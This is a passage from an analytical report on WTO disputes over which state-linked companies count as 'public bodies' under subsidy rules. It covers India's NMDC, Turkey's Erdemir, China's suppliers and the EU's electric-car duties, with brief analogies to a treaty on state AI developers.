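India replied that no evidence showed that mining was a governmental function in India or anywhere else. It said Commerce had not studied the Indian laws on the government's functions or the practice of other WTO members. The United States answered that such a study might be useful in some cases but was not required.

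Public ownership of the ore proves less than the United States suggested. India's government also granted mining rights to steel companies, a separate alleged subsidy in DS436. Those companies were also mining public minerals, but few people would say they were performing a governmental function. The better evidence is that the government created NMDC to mine public minerals. By the same reasoning, an AI laboratory that a government founded to build models for its public services would be easier to classify as a state developer than a start-up in which the treasury had bought shares.

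The United States was uneasy with its own argument. In the same document, it complained that the Appellate Body's talk of governmental functions, conduct and authority had confused governments and panels. It warned that a test based on functions could give WTO members different obligations, because a state mining company just like NMDC might not count as a public body where landowners own the minerals under their land. The United States preferred to say that when a company under meaningful government control sells something cheaply, the government is giving away its own resources.

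The compliance dispute went to the original panel, which had sided with Commerce on NMDC the first time. Raja (2019), in *US failed to comply in dispute over Indian steel products*, reports that the panel ruled on 15 November 2019 that India had not shown the new finding to be inconsistent with Article 1.1(a)(1). India had the burden of proof at this stage, so the ruling is weaker than a finding that NMDC was a public body.

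The United States lost on other points. The panel found fault with Commerce's treatment of iron ore leases and with part of the US analysis of the harm to domestic steelmakers. It also found that the United States had done nothing to correct a statute that the Appellate Body had ruled against in 2014.

On 18 December 2019 the United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could no longer hear appeals, without filing a submission (Madhyamam's *India, US agree to resolve amicably dispute over steel import duty*). The appeal blocked adoption of the whole report, including the part on NMDC that the United States had won.

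In June 2023, India and the United States negotiated an end to six WTO cases, three brought by each side. USTR's *United States Announces Major Resolution of Key Trade Issues with India* lists DS436 among them. *India-US WTO disputes trade-off*, from India's Ministry of Commerce and Industry, describes two years of talks and calls the package unprecedented at the WTO. The settlement came eleven years after India's complaint, and there was still no binding decision on whether NMDC was a public body.

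### A pension fund between the state and the steel

India's government held its shares in NMDC directly, but in the Turkish dispute, DS523, the US Commerce Department had to trace the state's influence through OYAK, the armed forces' pension fund.

Erdemir began producing flat steel in 1965 as a public corporation, and in 2002 it took over Isdemir, another state steelmaker. The government privatised Erdemir in October 2005, and OYAK acquired 49.29 per cent of it for $2.77 billion, according to Daily Sabah (2019). By 2019 another 47.63 per cent traded on the Istanbul stock exchange, and Erdemir held the remaining 3.08 per cent itself. Because a company's own shares normally carry no votes, OYAK probably had a narrow majority of about 50.9 per cent.

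The state also has a more direct connection to Erdemir, through its board. KAP's *Ereğli Demir ve Çelik Fabrikaları T.A.Ş*, a company profile on Turkey's public disclosure platform, lists board seats for OYAK companies and one for the government's privatisation agency. A senior official has represented the agency on Erdemir's board since September 2012 and also sits on Isdemir's board. One seat does not give the state control, but it could matter a great deal if it carried a veto.

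Commerce had imposed duties on several kinds of Turkish steel pipe. It reasoned that the pipe makers bought subsidised hot-rolled steel from Erdemir and Isdemir, which it considered public bodies. To link the steelmakers to the government through the pension fund OYAK, Commerce had to show that the government controlled the fund and that the fund controlled the steelmakers. Even then, it needed to show that the steelmakers had governmental authority.

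OYAK's control of Erdemir was probably the easiest part to prove, since it had about half the votes and many of the other shares were publicly traded. The government's connection to OYAK was harder to prove because a military pension fund, though obviously close to the state, invests money for its members' pensions. USTR told the panel in its *U.S. Second Written Submission* (2018) that Commerce had never found OYAK itself to be a public body. That protected Commerce from Turkey's separate claim about OYAK, but if the fund was not a public body, its votes at Erdemir were not obviously the government's.

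In December 2018 the panel found that Commerce had applied the wrong legal standard and had not given "a reasoned and adequate explanation" for treating Erdemir and Isdemir as public bodies (EUROMETAL's *WTO largely upholds Turkey's challenge of US pipe duties*). The finding covered three original investigations and a later review of an older duty. Whatever OYAK's position, Commerce had not established that the steelmakers had governmental authority. This was not surprising after the NMDC ruling, because the Turkish state's connection to Erdemir was looser than the Indian government's connection to NMDC. In that case, a 98 per cent direct holding and a say over nine of 13 directors had not been enough to show that the miner was a public body.

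The United States appealed in January 2019. USTR's *U.S. Appellant Submission* (2019) argued that the panel had made Turkey's case for it by using evidence Turkey had offered about OYAK to decide the claim about Erdemir and Isdemir. The complaint may be fair on procedure, but it is weak on substance, because the United States had itself included Commerce's evaluation of OYAK in its defence of the findings on the steelmakers. The panel could hardly judge that defence without looking at the fund.

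OYAK's role also complicates the US idea that a public body is a company whose resources a government can use as its own. Suppose NMDC and Erdemir each gave their customers discounts worth $10 million. India's government, as owner of 98 per cent of NMDC, would bear $9.8 million of the cost. At Erdemir, OYAK would bear about half the cost, perhaps ultimately at the expense of soldiers' pensions, and outside shareholders would bear the rest. The Turkish treasury might lose nothing directly. The government could still have used its influence to obtain the discount, but that would need separate proof. An AI treaty would face the same problem if a public pension fund held a large stake in a developer.

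The Appellate Body never decided the appeal, and the United States still listed the WTO dispute as pending in July 2025. The 2014 decision on NMDC is therefore the only ruling on these companies that has taken legal effect.

### The weight of each type of evidence

Neither dispute produced a scoring system for evidence of control, and the panel in the Turkish case judged Commerce's explanation as a whole. The table therefore shows the role of each type of evidence and, where it is clear from the rulings, its weight.

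| Evidence | NMDC (India) | Erdemir and Isdemir (Turkey) |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | The state held 98 per cent directly. The Appellate Body considered this relevant but insufficient, even together with appointments. | OYAK held 49.29 per cent of Erdemir. Commerce's case failed despite this holding. |
| Appointments | The government appointed two of 13 directors and approved seven. The Appellate Body treated this as a separate factor from shares, but still a formal sign of control. | OYAK companies and the privatisation agency have board seats. Under the 2014 reasoning, seats alone would not be enough. |
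| Statutory mandate | Commerce did not rely on one at first. Its second case relied on India's ownership of minerals and NMDC's founding purpose, and India failed to overturn it. | Commerce did not adequately show that the steelmakers had governmental authority, from a statute or any other source. |
| Policy plans | The Appellate Body said that policy for the sector could help to classify a company. The later record included two reports on mining policy. | The panel considered Turkey's economic programme for 2012–2014, but on whether a subsidy programme existed and not on public-body status. |
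| Actual instructions | Commerce had not examined whether the government used its control. This was a main reason for its defeat in 2014. | The panel separately considered whether Commerce had overlooked evidence that Erdemir behaved commercially. |

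## The second China case: judging the entity or its conduct, and the US revolt against the test

In its first decisions on the Indian miner and the Turkish steelmakers, the US Department of Commerce had too little evidence of governmental authority. In a second dispute with China (DS437), it relied on more than 3,100 pages of evidence about the Chinese state and won on its revised public-body findings. In July 2019, the WTO's Appellate Body rejected China's argument that a supplier's governmental function must be connected to the particular sale under investigation. The United States still attacked the ruling because the Appellate Body had kept the governmental-authority test.

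### Two findings to redo

China brought the case in May 2012. It challenged duties that followed 17 US investigations opened between 2007 and 2012, according to the WTO report on the first appeal. The goods included solar panels, several kinds of steel pipe, kitchen shelving and citric acid. As in the 2011 case, many of the alleged subsidies were cheap inputs from state firms.

In July 2014, the panel found that in 12 of the investigations Commerce had treated suppliers as public bodies solely because the Chinese government owned most of their shares or otherwise controlled them. The panel also ruled against Commerce's general practice of presuming that a majority government-owned company was a public body unless someone showed otherwise. The 2011 ruling had made these findings easy, and neither side appealed them.

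The dispute about prices was harder. To measure the benefit from cheap steel, Commerce had compared the suppliers' prices with prices outside China, arguing that the Chinese government had distorted the domestic market. The panel allowed this, but the Appellate Body reversed the panel. Commerce therefore had until 1 April 2016 to redo both its public-body findings and its price comparisons.

### The Public Bodies Memorandum

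Commerce had already written most of its new public-body argument. In May 2012, to comply with the 2011 ruling, it wrote an analysis of the Chinese state called the Public Bodies Memorandum and a companion paper on the Communist Party. It now added both to the files of the 12 reopened cases. The analysis ran to more than 90 pages in all, according to USTR's *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2017). The exhibits listed in USTR's *First Written Submission of the United States of America* (2017) include China's constitution, its company law, its law on state-owned assets, a five-year plan and the Party's own constitution.

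The Appellate Body had said in 2011 that a country's own legal order may help show which functions are governmental there. Commerce therefore started with China's constitution, where it found a mandate to "maintain and uphold the socialist market economy", including a leading role for the state sector. It treated this mandate as the governmental function and cited industrial policies and five-year plans in support.

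Commerce then had to connect companies to that function. The WTO report of July 2019 lists the signs of control it relied on. The government gave state firms benefits and steered them towards its policy goals with incentives and demands. It chose its shareholdings to keep control of the state sector and used state firms to manage competition. A state commission supervised the firms, the government controlled appointments, and the Party had committees inside companies.

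The companion paper explained why the Party's influence should count. Commerce accepted that the Party and the state are separate organisations, but it found that the Party makes policies, the state carries them out and the Party supervises the results. It concluded that the two together form China's "government" under US subsidy law. Without this conclusion, a Party committee in a steel mill would not be evidence of government control.

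Commerce concluded that any Chinese company in which the government had full or controlling ownership was a public body. A company with a significant but smaller state stake could be one if certain industrial plans covered it and the government used it to uphold the socialist market economy. A company with little or no formal state ownership could also be one if the government meaningfully controlled it. Commerce said it would decide case by case for companies in the last two groups.

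For majority-owned companies, Commerce reached the same result as under the presumption that the panel had ruled against in 2014, but for different reasons. It now cited a governmental function, a legal source for that function and evidence that the government used its control over the companies, all of which the Appellate Body had asked for.

But the function is so broad that the argument is nearly circular. If the governmental function is to maintain a leading state sector, a state steel mill performs it by staying in business under state ownership. Almost any Chinese state company would qualify. Commerce can fairly answer that it took the function from China's constitution. China also told Commerce that it held shares in companies partly to maintain a socialist market economy and partly to earn a return on public resources.

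### What Commerce knew about the suppliers

Commerce classified every supplier in the 12 cases as a public body. It had asked China for information about the suppliers, including their owners and how they made decisions. China did not reply in seven cases, so Commerce applied the facts-available rule and used the memorandum as its evidence. In the other five, most of the suppliers were majority state-owned, and Commerce classified them as public bodies based on its general finding about such companies. For suppliers with a smaller state stake, it said that China had withheld information about their ownership and management, and it again relied on the memorandum.

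China offered contrary evidence in its replies in the five cases. It said that neither the government nor the Party set production or price targets for the suppliers, that industrial plans were only a framework, and that the Party played no role in choosing or monitoring senior managers. The claim about managers fits poorly with the evidence in the 2011 case that the Party influenced the choice of state bank chiefs, though these suppliers were not banks. The claim about prices deserved more attention because it concerned the conduct that Commerce was calling a subsidy.

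In March 2018 the compliance panel, which had to decide whether the United States had corrected its breaches, upheld the revised findings. It said that an investigating authority could rely on a range of evidence taken as a whole, because governments can give companies authority in many ways and governmental functions vary between countries. It also declined to judge the socialist-market-economy function in the abstract. That was cautious, but it meant nobody at the WTO decided whether a function can be too general to distinguish one company from another.

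### China's argument about the transaction

China changed its position during the dispute. It first argued that a public body must have the power to regulate others, which the 2014 panel rejected. At the start of the compliance case, it argued that a company must be exercising governmental authority when it makes the loan or sale. It later argued for a looser test, a "clear logical connection" between the company's governmental function and the alleged subsidy. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the August 15, 2019, DSB Meeting* (2019) describes these as three incorrect readings, each of which China presented as consistent with the Appellate Body's earlier rulings.

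The final version of China's argument was the most reasonable. China accepted that the function and the sale need not be identical, but it wanted Commerce to ask whether supplying steel was a governmental function in China. Commerce had instead asked which functions are governmental in China generally, chosen a very broad one and then counted every sale. China thought it made no sense to hold a state responsible for a sale unrelated to the authority it had given the seller.

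China supported this with the 2011 finding on state banks, in which the Appellate Body relied on evidence that the government controlled the banks in the exercise of their functions. China read this as control over lending, the conduct at issue. It also cited Article 5 of the ILC articles on state responsibility, which concerns the capacity in which an entity acted. China added that the United States had itself argued in the Indian case that the relevant governmental functions are those in the SCM Agreement's list of financial contributions. The United States denied that the two arguments were the same.

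The United States answered that the test under the agreement is whether the entity is governmental, not whether the transaction is. It argued that, on China's reading, a public body could avoid the subsidy rules by acting outside its normal role. For instance, a state development bank with a mandate to lend could give away steel, and the rules would not cover the gift because it was unrelated to lending. The United States also noted that the 2011 definition covers an entity that "possesses" or "is vested with" governmental authority, so the entity need not be exercising that authority at the time.

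### Why the inquiry concerns the entity

The Appellate Body agreed with the United States on this point. An investigating authority must look at the entity's core characteristics and its relationship with the government, but it need not connect each transaction to a governmental function. A ministry's acts count as the state's whatever their nature. The Appellate Body saw no reason to treat a public body's acts differently, because a public body is also governmental.

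Its best argument relied on the separate rule on private bodies, which already requires proof of entrustment or direction. If an authority also had to connect a public body's conduct to the government for each sale, the two tests would be nearly the same and the agreement would hardly need the public-body category. Australia, a third party, added that proving a connection for every transaction would be impractical.

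The Appellate Body said that the evidence on the banks in 2011 had covered more than lending. It included the government's appointment of chief executives, which concerned the banks as organisations.

Conduct still matters as evidence. If a state mill has sold cheaply to favoured industries for years, that pattern may help to show that the mill performs a governmental function. Once the authority has classified the mill as a public body, it does not have to show that any particular sale was part of the pattern.

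Suppose a state agency tests AI models and decides which ones companies may sell. The agency also rents out computing time, and it gives a chip maker a low rate at night, when the agency's machines are idle. The agency's power over model sales would probably make it a public body. The cheap computing time would then count as a government provision of services, even though the rental has nothing to do with testing. A country that imports the chips would still have to show that the low rate conferred a benefit and was specific. On China's reading, that country would also have had to connect the rental to the agency's governmental function.

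The European Union had suggested that, in unusual cases, an entity with two clearly separate and independent areas of activity might be a public body in one and not in the other. This exception would cover the agency in the example if a separate division rented out the machines on commercial terms. The Appellate Body did not adopt the idea, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that all of a public body's conduct counts.

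An entity test would make an AI treaty easier to apply, because once inspectors know that a laboratory belongs to the state, they do not have to find out who ordered each training run. But the test could reach too far at mixed institutions. A university that trains one model for a defence ministry could count as a state developer for all its research, unless the drafters allow parts of an institution to be classified separately.

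### How much the United States won

The Appellate Body decided less than the result suggests. China had also claimed that Commerce misunderstood meaningful control, relied on ownership alone and ignored evidence in the five cases where China had replied. But China asked for a ruling on these claims only if the Appellate Body accepted its argument about the transaction. The Appellate Body rejected that argument, so it did not rule on the other claims.

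The 2018 panel's approval of the revised findings therefore took effect without appellate review of how Commerce had applied the test. China's separate attack on the memorandum as a general rule failed in the same way. The panel had also thought that Commerce could supplement or disregard the memorandum in any investigation. That was formally true, but Commerce had little reason to depart from an analysis that produced the answer it wanted.

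The Appellate Body also rejected the United States' proposed definition, which was again based on government control of an entity's resources. As in the Indian case, it said that such control is only evidence.

### The prices behind the $645 million

China won the right to seek large-scale retaliation despite losing on the revised public-body findings. The table separates the issues.

| Stage | Public bodies | Price benchmarks | Specificity |
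|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, July 2014 | China won in 12 investigations and against the ownership presumption. | The United States won. | China won in part. |
| First appeal, adopted January 2015 | Neither side appealed. | China won. | The Appellate Body reversed part of the panel's reasoning but could not finish the analysis. |
| Compliance panel, March 2018 | The United States won on its revised findings. China won on the original solar-panel decision and five reviews of other duties. | China won in four of the revised cases. | China won in 11 of the revised cases. |
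| Second appeal, July 2019 | The Appellate Body upheld the US win on the legal test. | The Appellate Body upheld China's win. | The Appellate Body upheld China's win. |

The Appellate Body accepted that an investigating authority may use foreign prices in more situations than China wanted, including some where the government has not set the domestic price. But the authority must show that government intervention distorted the price of the specific input. Commerce had mostly described state involvement in the Chinese steel sector as a whole. It had not explained how that involvement changed the prices of the kinds of steel that pipe makers bought, and for the three pipe products it had not properly considered commercial price data in the file.

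General evidence about the Chinese state was therefore enough to classify the suppliers but not to reject Chinese prices. Rejecting domestic prices can change the size of a duty. In the earlier hypothetical case, a state mill classified as a public body sells steel at $500 a tonne to a pipe maker, who turns it into pipe worth $800. If the authority can use the $600 that mills abroad charge, the subsidy is $100, or 12.5 per cent of the value of the pipe. If it has to use the $510 that other mills in the same country charge, the subsidy is $10, or 1.25 per cent.

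Commerce also failed to show that the cheap inputs were specific to certain enterprises. It had argued that few industries used them, and this argument required it to identify a subsidy programme and consider how long the programme had operated. Commerce dated the sales by state firms to China's first five-year plan (1953–1957) or earlier, but the Appellate Body agreed with the panel that repeated sales do not by themselves prove a plan to subsidise.

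After WTO members adopted the report in August 2019, China asked for permission to retaliate against $2.4 billion of trade a year. *China can seek $645 million in retaliation in US CVD dispute* (Raja, 2022) reports that China later reduced its request to $788.75 million, while the United States argued for no more than $106 million. On 26 January 2022 the arbitrators set the amount at $645.121 million a year. They estimated how much more China would have sold in 2017 if the duties had followed WTO rules, using a model that treats the same good from different countries as imperfect substitutes.

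The award covered ten products. It rested on flaws in Commerce's price benchmarks in four proceedings and its failure to establish specificity in all ten, not on the revised public-body findings. In a statement the same day, USTR (2022) blamed "erroneous Appellate Body interpretations" and called for reform of WTO rules. Defining every state-controlled company as a public body would not have prevented this award, because Commerce would still have needed to justify its price benchmarks and specificity findings.

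China said it would watch how the United States complied and reserved the right to take further action, according to Third World Network. USTR's case page, *Countervailing Duty Measures on Certain Products from China*, still listed the dispute as pending in July 2026.

### The separate opinion

One of the three Appellate Body members on the 2019 appeal agreed that China should lose on the public-body issue but objected to the test. *Separate Opinion in Today's Appellate Body Report* (2019), a post on a trade-law blog, reproduces the member's opinion on this point. The member wrote that governmental authority is one way to identify a public body, and that the "original mistake" in 2011 was to require it in every case. Later rulings had repeated the phrase while adding factors that seemed to undermine it.

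DS437 gives this criticism some support. China and the United States both claimed to apply the 2011 definition but disagreed about whether it concerned the company or the sale. The majority settled that disagreement but did not say how specific a governmental function has to be.

The dissenting member proposed a replacement test. A company may be a public body if the government could use it to pass on something of value, by controlling either the company itself or only its conduct. An investigating authority would not also have to find that the company had governmental authority. This would reverse much of the 2014 ruling on India's iron ore miner, in which the Appellate Body asked whether the government actually used its control. Under the dissent's test, a 98 per cent shareholding would usually be good evidence that the government could use its control.

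The replacement test is easier to apply but not much clearer. It still requires a case-by-case decision based on the entity's characteristics, its ties to the government and the country's legal and economic environment. It also doesn't specify how much control is enough or how often a government must be able to use it. The member wanted the Appellate Body to leave the rest to national authorities, as long as they gave adequate reasons and had enough evidence. Those authorities would include Commerce, whose decisions had caused the dispute.

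Japan had suggested in the same appeal that another sign of governmental authority is a structure that lets a company carry on activities a private firm could not reasonably sustain. This comes closer to what worries competitors, because it would pick out firms whose owners cover their losses.

### The US objections

At the meeting that adopted the report, the United States welcomed the rejection of China's argument but attacked the test the report left in place. It repeated its argument that a government-controlled company hands out public resources, and said that whether the company can regulate anyone is irrelevant. USTR also quoted the dissent at length and urged future panels to consider it.

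The argument about public resources is serious, and it fits the purpose of subsidy rules better than the comparison with regulators does. But the United States overstated its case by presenting the Appellate Body's test as dependent on regulatory power. The Appellate Body had said in the Indian case that a public body need not have such power, and the same US statement mentions that ruling a page later.

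The United States also said the Appellate Body had recognised that Commerce proved China used state firms to subsidise its economy. But in the public-body section of its report, the Appellate Body had described Commerce's analysis without reviewing it.

The stronger US complaint is about how much work the test requires. Commerce needed a long study of the Chinese state to establish what it had once presumed from share ownership, and a smaller country's investigating authority might not have the staff to do the same. That authority could perhaps reuse Commerce's evidence, as Commerce did from one case to the next, but only in cases against China.

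In January 2020 the trade ministers of the United States, the European Union and Japan jointly said that the Appellate Body's reading undermined the subsidy rules and that an entity should not need governmental authority to count as a public body. They agreed to keep working on a new definition. This was a shift for the EU, which had told the Appellate Body in DS437 that a public body must have governmental authority. In that case, though, the EU was describing existing law, while the ministers were discussing what the law should be.

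In its May 2019 reform proposals, China opposed special rules for state-owned enterprises. In its disputes, it had argued for narrower definitions of "public body" than the Appellate Body would accept. Since WTO members normally change their rules by consensus, China can block a wider definition.

### Public bodies and the blocked appointments

*Why Reform is Needed* (Ahn, 2021) describes the public-body debate as one of the most controversial about the legitimacy of WTO dispute settlement, and connects it to whether the WTO can handle China's state capitalism. The United States clearly cared about the issue, but it is harder to show that the issue caused it to block appointments to the Appellate Body.

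The US complaints covered much more than public bodies. In February 2020 USTR published a long report criticising the Appellate Body's procedures and several of its interpretations, including those on public bodies, price benchmarks and anti-dumping duties. In January 2015, after the first DS437 appeal, the United States had criticised the Appellate Body for its ruling on benchmarks and for going beyond the parties' arguments. It did not complain about public bodies then, because neither side had appealed that point.

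Two leading US objections were that Appellate Body members kept working on appeals after their terms had ended and that the body missed its 90-day deadline. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the September 30, 2019, DSB Meeting* (2019) records both complaints in an unrelated dispute over Ukrainian duties on ammonium nitrate. Both problems also arose in DS437, where the second appeal took 445 days and one of the three members, Shree Baboo Chekitan Servansing, had finished his term in September 2018. The Appellate Body's chair attributed the delay partly to a backlog and to the reduced number of members, so the US blockade had helped to cause it.

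The public-body rulings probably mattered most as an example of a wider grievance. The United States objected that the Appellate Body had added a requirement to the agreement and then treated its own wording as binding precedent. A commentary from WITA (2019), a Washington trade association, cited the 2019 report and argued that a dispute system could not survive if it created obligations members had not accepted. A new definition of "public body" alone would not have met that objection.

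Most other members wanted the vacancies on the Appellate Body filled, whatever they thought of its rulings. The EU, Japan and China criticised the impasse in mid-2019, as Third World Network reported. A few months later, the EU and Japan joined the US in calling for a new definition of "public body", which suggests that a government could reject the test without wanting to disable the Appellate Body.

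## The EU's electric-car duties: when private suppliers are treated as arms of the state

In the second China case, the US Department of Commerce used a general study of the Chinese state to classify suppliers, most of them state-owned. The European Commission went further in its investigation of Chinese electric cars. It treated the entire banking and battery supply industries as acting for the Chinese government, including companies with private or foreign owners. It had few documents from the companies because almost none answered its questions.

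The Commission opened the investigation on 4 October 2023 on its own initiative, without the usual complaint from industry. It sampled three Chinese groups, BYD, Geely and SAIC, and examined Tesla's Shanghai factory separately at Tesla's request. The investigation covered the year to September 2023. The Commission imposed provisional duties in July 2024 and set out its final findings in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2754* (2024).

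### State banks and private banks

The Commission classified the 15 state-owned commercial banks that had financed the sampled groups as public bodies. It checked the state's shareholding in each bank separately, using annual reports and other public sources. To show that the state controlled the banks, it relied mostly on evidence about Chinese state banks in general. Since 2017, their articles of association have given the Communist Party a role in supervision and decisions. Article 34 of the banking law, which had supported Commerce's case in 2011, ties lending to industrial policy. Only the Export-Import Bank of China (EXIM) cooperated, and only in part. The state appoints its managers, and the Commission reasoned that the other banks had the same governance structure and followed the same rules.

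The Commission described the banks' governmental function as providing cheap finance to an industry that national plans encourage. This is much narrower than the function Commerce had chosen, upholding the "socialist market economy", and it is directly connected to the loans under investigation. But it also describes the alleged subsidy, so the Commission has to show that the loans were cheap before it can show that a bank performs this function. Whether the loans were cheap is supposed to be a separate question, that of benefit. The 2005 panel on Korea's export bank had warned against mixing that question with whether a lender is a public body.

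The evidence on price was that the car makers borrowed at rates close to or below China's Loan Prime Rate, which banks quote for their best customers, though the Commission did not think the car makers belonged in that group. It replaced their Chinese AAA credit ratings with a B, citing debt and, for Geely and SAIC, liquidity problems. China's government defended SAIC's rating by citing a web page that was about a different company, a Latin American maker of sweets and biscuits.

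The Commission treated private banks as entrusted or directed by the government to lend cheaply. It applied the same reasoning to the state banks as a fallback. Its evidence was that the same laws and policies applied to all banks and that private banks had lent on similar terms. China replied that entrustment or direction requires an affirmative act by the government and cannot be a by-product of regulation. It added that a competitive market would produce similar terms.

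China's second point is a good one, because a private bank that wants a large car maker as a customer has to match the state banks' rates, whether or not anyone directs it to. The Commission answered that the similarity showed private banks were also lending below market rates. That may be true, but it does not show why they did so.

### Battery makers and their associations

The European Commission found that the companies making batteries and lithium iron phosphate (LFP), a battery material, were public bodies and that, even if they were not, the government had entrusted or directed them to sell cheaply to car makers.

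Part of the evidence came from government plans. China's 2017 action plan for batteries included provisions on their price per kilowatt-hour, and its industry ministry had said it would push raw-material prices back to a "reasonable level". China said the plans were not mandatory, but the Commission pointed to laws that require local governments to carry them out.

The Commission relied heavily on two battery industry associations to connect the plans to individual companies. It found that the State Council, China's cabinet, managed both, that Party bodies took part in their decisions, and that members had to follow the associations' directions. China cited a reform that had separated industry associations from the government. The Commission said the same reform kept them financially dependent on the authorities and under Party control.

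Geely objected that some of its suppliers might not belong to either association. The Commission said it could not rule out that any given supplier was a member, because neither association published a full membership list. It also argued that membership was only one factor and that government policy had distorted the whole market. BYD and the Chinese government pointed out that suppliers charged different prices, which seems odd if the state was setting them. The Commission replied that the variation was irrelevant if government intervention had pushed all the prices below market level.

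CATL, a privately owned battery maker, was the hardest case. It said its partnerships with state firms were commercial and that it set its own prices. The Commission cited CATL's dealings with local governments and a clause in its articles of association on transactions whose prices the state stipulates. CATL explained that the clause only exempted such transactions from a shareholder vote and did not show that any had taken place. China added that its official list of state-set prices did not include batteries. The Commission asked why CATL would need the clause if the state never set prices in its industry. The clause is weak evidence of state price-setting, since companies often have rules for things that never happen.

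The Commission also noted that CATL's profit margin had fallen in China and risen abroad between December 2021 and June 2022, and concluded that government policy was forcing CATL to sell cheaply at home. But both dates fall before the investigation period, and oversupply is a more ordinary explanation. The Commission itself found that China was making far more battery cells than it needed, with a surplus of 43 per cent during the investigation period. A surplus that large would push down domestic prices without any instruction to CATL. The Commission blamed the surplus on government policy too, but a government can encourage too many factories without directing any of them to sell cheaply.

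The finding also covered the Nanjing battery factory of LG, a South Korean company. LG had signed a memorandum with the city government in 2014 and set up a joint venture with two state-owned partners to build the first phase. According to a report the Commission cited, the city's help would give the batteries "price advantages". This shows that LG received public support, but a subsidy does not give a company governmental authority; otherwise, most large factories in Europe might count as public bodies.

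The evidence on Hunan Yuneng, which supplied LFP to BYD, was stronger. A municipal state-owned company held a stake in it, and the local government had set revenue targets for it. The Commission also reported that the Party branch at a subsidiary had joined a local Party committee for the industry, through which it found a cheaper source of hydrogen peroxide. This is evidence that the Party was involved in the business, but not that it told the company what to charge for LFP.

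### What the Commission did not receive

The Commission used the facts-available rule to fill many of the gaps. Some of its substitutes were specific and easy to check, but others were closer to guesses.

| Who withheld information | What was missing | What the Commission used or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| China's government | The owner of the company holding nearly 90 per cent of EXIM's paid-in capital | Public sources showed that the state's foreign-exchange administration owned it. |
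| China's government | Replies from banks, to which it had not forwarded the questionnaires | Laws, Party rules, recent reports and findings from earlier cases showed how banks behaved. |
| China's government | The member list of one battery association | More suppliers might be members. |
| CATL | A questionnaire reply, which two car groups had asked it to provide | Its falling profits in China reflected government policy. |
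| Hunan Yuneng | A questionnaire reply | The average price BYD paid to unrelated suppliers replaced Yuneng's price. |
| SAIC | Full details of its grants | All the grants were specific and related to electric cars. |
| SAIC | Battery purchase data that the Commission could verify | Geely's purchases for similar cars stood in for SAIC's. |

China argued that the Commission should have sent the questionnaires to the banks itself. The Commission answered that it learned which banks were relevant only from the car makers' replies, and that China had obtained answers from banks in earlier investigations. As the banks' regulator, the government could probably have done so again. But the Commission used the lack of a reply to justify its finding about private banks, even though a private bank that never received a questionnaire had not refused to answer it.

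### Why SAIC's rate was twice BYD's

The definitive duties were 7.8 per cent for Tesla, 17.0 per cent for BYD, 18.8 per cent for Geely and 35.3 per cent for SAIC. The table groups the subsidies the European Commission found and gives them as percentages of the value of the imported cars. The columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Subsidy | BYD | Geely | SAIC | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
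| Cheap batteries or LFP | 7.2 | 9.6 | 12.6 | 4.4 |
| Loans, bonds and other finance | 3.8 | 4.0 | 8.5 | none |
| Grants | 0.6 | 2.3 | 8.2 | 0.3 |
| Payments for electric-car sales | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Cheap land | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Tax breaks and other items | 2.3 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Total | 17.0 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 7.8 |

The first two rows depend mainly on how the Commission classified suppliers and banks. Without those two rows, the rates would be roughly 6 per cent for BYD, 5 for Geely, 14 for SAIC and 3 for Tesla. The other subsidies came from the government itself, so the Commission did not need to classify their providers.

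Under the subsidy rules, the provider of the money or goods must count as government, but the owner of the company receiving them is irrelevant. SAIC's higher rate is therefore not a penalty for state ownership, even though SAIC belongs mainly to the city of Shanghai while BYD and Geely are privately controlled. Tesla's Shanghai factory has an American owner and still faced a duty, more than half of it because of batteries.

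Most of the gap between SAIC and Geely comes from batteries, finance and grants, and the Commission relied on facts available for SAIC in all three. It based SAIC's battery figure on Geely's purchases but left out batteries for models unlike SAIC's, which made the figure higher than Geely's own. The figure is therefore weak evidence of what SAIC paid. Most of the benefit from bonds came from finance companies that had not replied, including VW Finance and GMAC. SAIC said it could not compel its joint-venture partners to cooperate, and one issuer of securities belonged entirely to such a partner. Part of the state-owned group's high rate therefore came from businesses that the Chinese state did not wholly own.

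State ownership may have mattered more for the grants. A city might well give more money to a car maker it owns, but SAIC withheld the records that could have shown whether this happened. BYD supplied its records, and the Commission assessed its grants at only 0.6 per cent.

Other companies that cooperated faced a duty of 20.7 per cent, and those that did not faced SAIC's rate. The Commission amended the measures in February 2026 after a partial review, according to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/330* (2026).

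### China's challenge at the WTO

China requested consultations on 4 November 2024, less than a week after the Commission adopted the duties. USTR's *Definitive Countervailing Duties on New Battery Electric Vehicles from China* lists the dispute, DS630, as pending. Kanth (2025) reported that the talks failed and that China asked for a panel in March 2025. WTO members established one on 25 April, according to a WTO note.

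During the investigation, China objected that the Commission must examine each bank and supplier individually. It also argued that the Commission had ignored laws protecting the banks' independence and had drawn punitive conclusions from missing information. The Appellate Body's 2019 ruling that the inquiry concerns the entity supports the first objection. The Commission examined CATL and Hunan Yuneng individually, but for many other suppliers it relied on conditions across the whole market. Its defence is stronger on the second point because, unlike Commerce in its first decisions on India's iron ore miner, it answered the other side's arguments at length, if not always convincingly.

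The panel has not yet ruled, and the news site RegFollower reports that a ruling is not expected until mid-2027. On 2 July 2026, the United States spoke at the third-party session of the panel's first substantive meeting (USTR's *Oral Statement of the United States of America* (2026)). Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, addressed both the meaning of "public body" and the facts-available rule in Article 12.7 of the SCM Agreement in its *Third Party Oral Statement of Australia* (2026).

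USTR repeated its public-resources argument to the panel. The wider definition it wants would help the EU with the state banks but probably not with CATL, whose private shareholders bear much of the cost if it sells too cheaply. For CATL, the EU may do better with its finding of entrustment or direction, which the panel could accept even if it rejects the finding that CATL is a public body.

In the WTO's *Agreed Procedures for Arbitration Under Article 25 of the DSU*, the EU and China agreed to send any appeal to arbitration, so neither can block a ruling by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body. The case could therefore produce a binding decision on whether an authority may classify private companies as arms of the state largely from evidence about their industry.

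### When the accused state holds the evidence

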